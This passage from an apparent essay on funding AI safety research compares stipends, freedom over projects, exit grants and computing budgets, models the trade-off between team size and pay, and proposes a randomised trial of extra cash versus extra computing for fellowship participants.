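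The same study supports freedom over projects, but it can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of length. Freedom may also save a charity money, since the biologists in Scott Stern's study accepted lower salaries in exchange for it. The drawback is that some people will choose problems that have little to do with reducing risk. The MATS Residency tries to deal with this by judging the quality of applicants' work first and then giving them a lot of independence. Anthropic's fellows choose from projects that fit the company's research priorities. This probably suits beginners better, but projects the company has already approved are less likely to produce ideas it has overlooked.

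There is little evidence about how published pay scales affect creative work. The most relevant experiment, published in 2012, measured satisfaction instead. The economists David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told randomly chosen University of California employees about a website listing everyone's pay. Those who earned less than the typical person in their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to look for other work, while better-paid employees became no more satisfied. A charity should therefore expect resentment if it publishes salaries that it can't justify. A scale with narrow levels and clear criteria would be easier to defend than METR's range, in which the best-paid person can earn 76% more than the worst-paid for nominally the same job.

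Matching employees' donations should appeal more to committed people than a raise of equal value, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes who applies. In a large experiment on donors to an American charity, the economists Dean Karlan and John List found in 2007 that a match increased giving by about 19%, but that matching each dollar with three did no better than matching it with one. If employees behave similarly, a more generous match may increase what charities receive without persuading staff to give more of their own money. For a safety charity, matching is also an odd use of money that donors gave for research.

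Exit grants look promising and cheap. If a charity promised six months' pay to any researcher who resigns or whose project ends, each grant would cost $150,000 at a salary of $300,000. If one researcher in ten used it each year, the average cost would be $15,000 per researcher a year, the same as a 5% raise. The grant would make it safer for researchers to try projects that may fail and to criticise their employer. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute offered something similar to scientists it dropped, but the only randomised evidence comes from the lemonade-stand game, where the benefit was not statistically clear. Good researchers might also use the money to leave sooner.

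A donor could offer similar grants to safety researchers at labs. Half a year's salary won't persuade a researcher to leave a few months before receiving shares worth $1 million, but it could cover the rent for someone with little savings while they look for another job or speak publicly about what worried them. The donor would have to pay regardless of what the researcher said, because a grant that depended on criticism would give them a new reason to exaggerate.

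### Two, three or four researchers

The choice between higher salaries, more people and more computing is easiest to see with a fixed budget. Suppose a charity has $1 million a year and, ignoring taxes and other costs, spends $600,000 on salaries and $400,000 on computing. It can hire four people at $150,000, three at $200,000 or two at $300,000. Let the team's total output be

$$Q = n\,a\left(\frac{c}{100{,}000}\right)^{\beta}$$

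where $n$ is the number of researchers, $c$ is each one's yearly computing budget in dollars, and $a$ is their ability compared with that of someone the charity could hire for $150,000. The exponent $\beta$ is how much computing matters. If it is 0.5, doubling a researcher's computing budget raises their output by 41%.

If everyone is equally able, four researchers produce the most whenever $\beta$ is less than 1. The smaller teams can match them only if the higher salaries attract better people. This is how much better those people would have to be:

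| Team | Computing each | If $\beta$ is 0.2 | If $\beta$ is 0.5 | If $\beta$ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at $200,000 | $133,000 | 26% | 15% | 6% |
| Two at $300,000 | $200,000 | 74% | 41% | 15% |

The decision therefore depends mainly on how much better a researcher the charity can get for $300,000 than for $150,000. If the better-paid researcher is 50% better, the charity should hire two people when $\beta$ is 0.5 or 0.8 and four when it is 0.2. No study has measured this difference for safety research, so the charity would have to judge it from the candidates who rejected its own offers. If it thinks the candidates who turn down $150,000 would do twice as much as those who accept, it should pay more.

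If everyone can learn from the same experiments, however, dividing the computing budget among more people doesn't reduce what they learn, so each of the two expensive researchers has to be twice as good as each of the four cheaper ones. Small teams also have fewer chances of a rare success, so doubling each person's chance barely makes up for halving the number of people. Four people who each have a 10% chance of an important discovery have a 34% chance of at least one between them, compared with 36% for two people who each have a 20% chance.

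The charity could also hire two people at $150,000 and give each of them $350,000 of computing. This beats hiring four people with $100,000 of computing each if $\beta$ is above about 0.55. If $\beta$ is 0.5, raising the two researchers' salaries to $300,000 each and cutting their computing to $200,000 each is worthwhile only if the higher salary attracts people who are at least 32% better. The charity therefore has to weigh computing against higher salaries as well as additional staff, and the value of computing may change quickly as AI agents improve.

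### A trial for a fellowship

A fellowship could test cheaply whether money changes what its fellows do. It would advertise its usual terms, pay everyone at least the promised amount, and tell applicants that a lottery would give some fellows extra support. A third of the fellows would get an extra $20,000 in cash, a third would get $20,000 of extra computing, and the rest would get neither. At MATS's current rates, the cash would raise a fellow's pay for 12 weeks from $15,000 to $35,000. Nobody would have to produce a paper or reach any other target to keep the money.

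Before the lottery, each fellow would describe three possible projects and say which they preferred. They would make their final choice two weeks after the lottery. If fellows who got cash switched to safer projects more often than the others, that would be a sign of harm, while switching to riskier ones more often would suggest that financial security helps. The laboratory experiments on pay and creativity did not measure this choice.

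A panel would score the original proposals and the finished work separately for novelty and usefulness, without knowing who had received what. It would score the work again after two years, when it would be easier to tell which ideas had led to useful results. The organisers would also record whether fellows stayed in AI safety, how much unpaid research they did after the stipend ended, and whether their views on AI risk had changed. They should publish their main measures before the trial starts, so they can't later pick whichever result looks best.

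The trial would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. If scores for the original proposals correlated at 0.5 with scores for the finished work, adjusting for the proposal scores would reduce this to about 130. Three groups of that size would require 390 fellows, which would take two years for a programme with 200 places a year. The extra cash and computing would cost about $5.2 million. Several fellowships could share the cost and finish sooner.

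Fellows who live and work together would soon find out who won the lottery, and those who got nothing might feel discouraged. The organisers could ask about this in a survey, but the best protection is to compare the cash group with the computing group, since both would have received something worth $20,000. A fellowship also needs this comparison to decide how to spend its next grant.

Everyone in this trial would have applied under the same terms, so it couldn't show whether higher stipends attract different people. To test that, the fellowship could advertise a higher stipend at randomly chosen universities the following year and pay that amount to everyone it accepted. It would have to recruit quickly, because applicants compare programmes online and would soon find out about the higher stipend.
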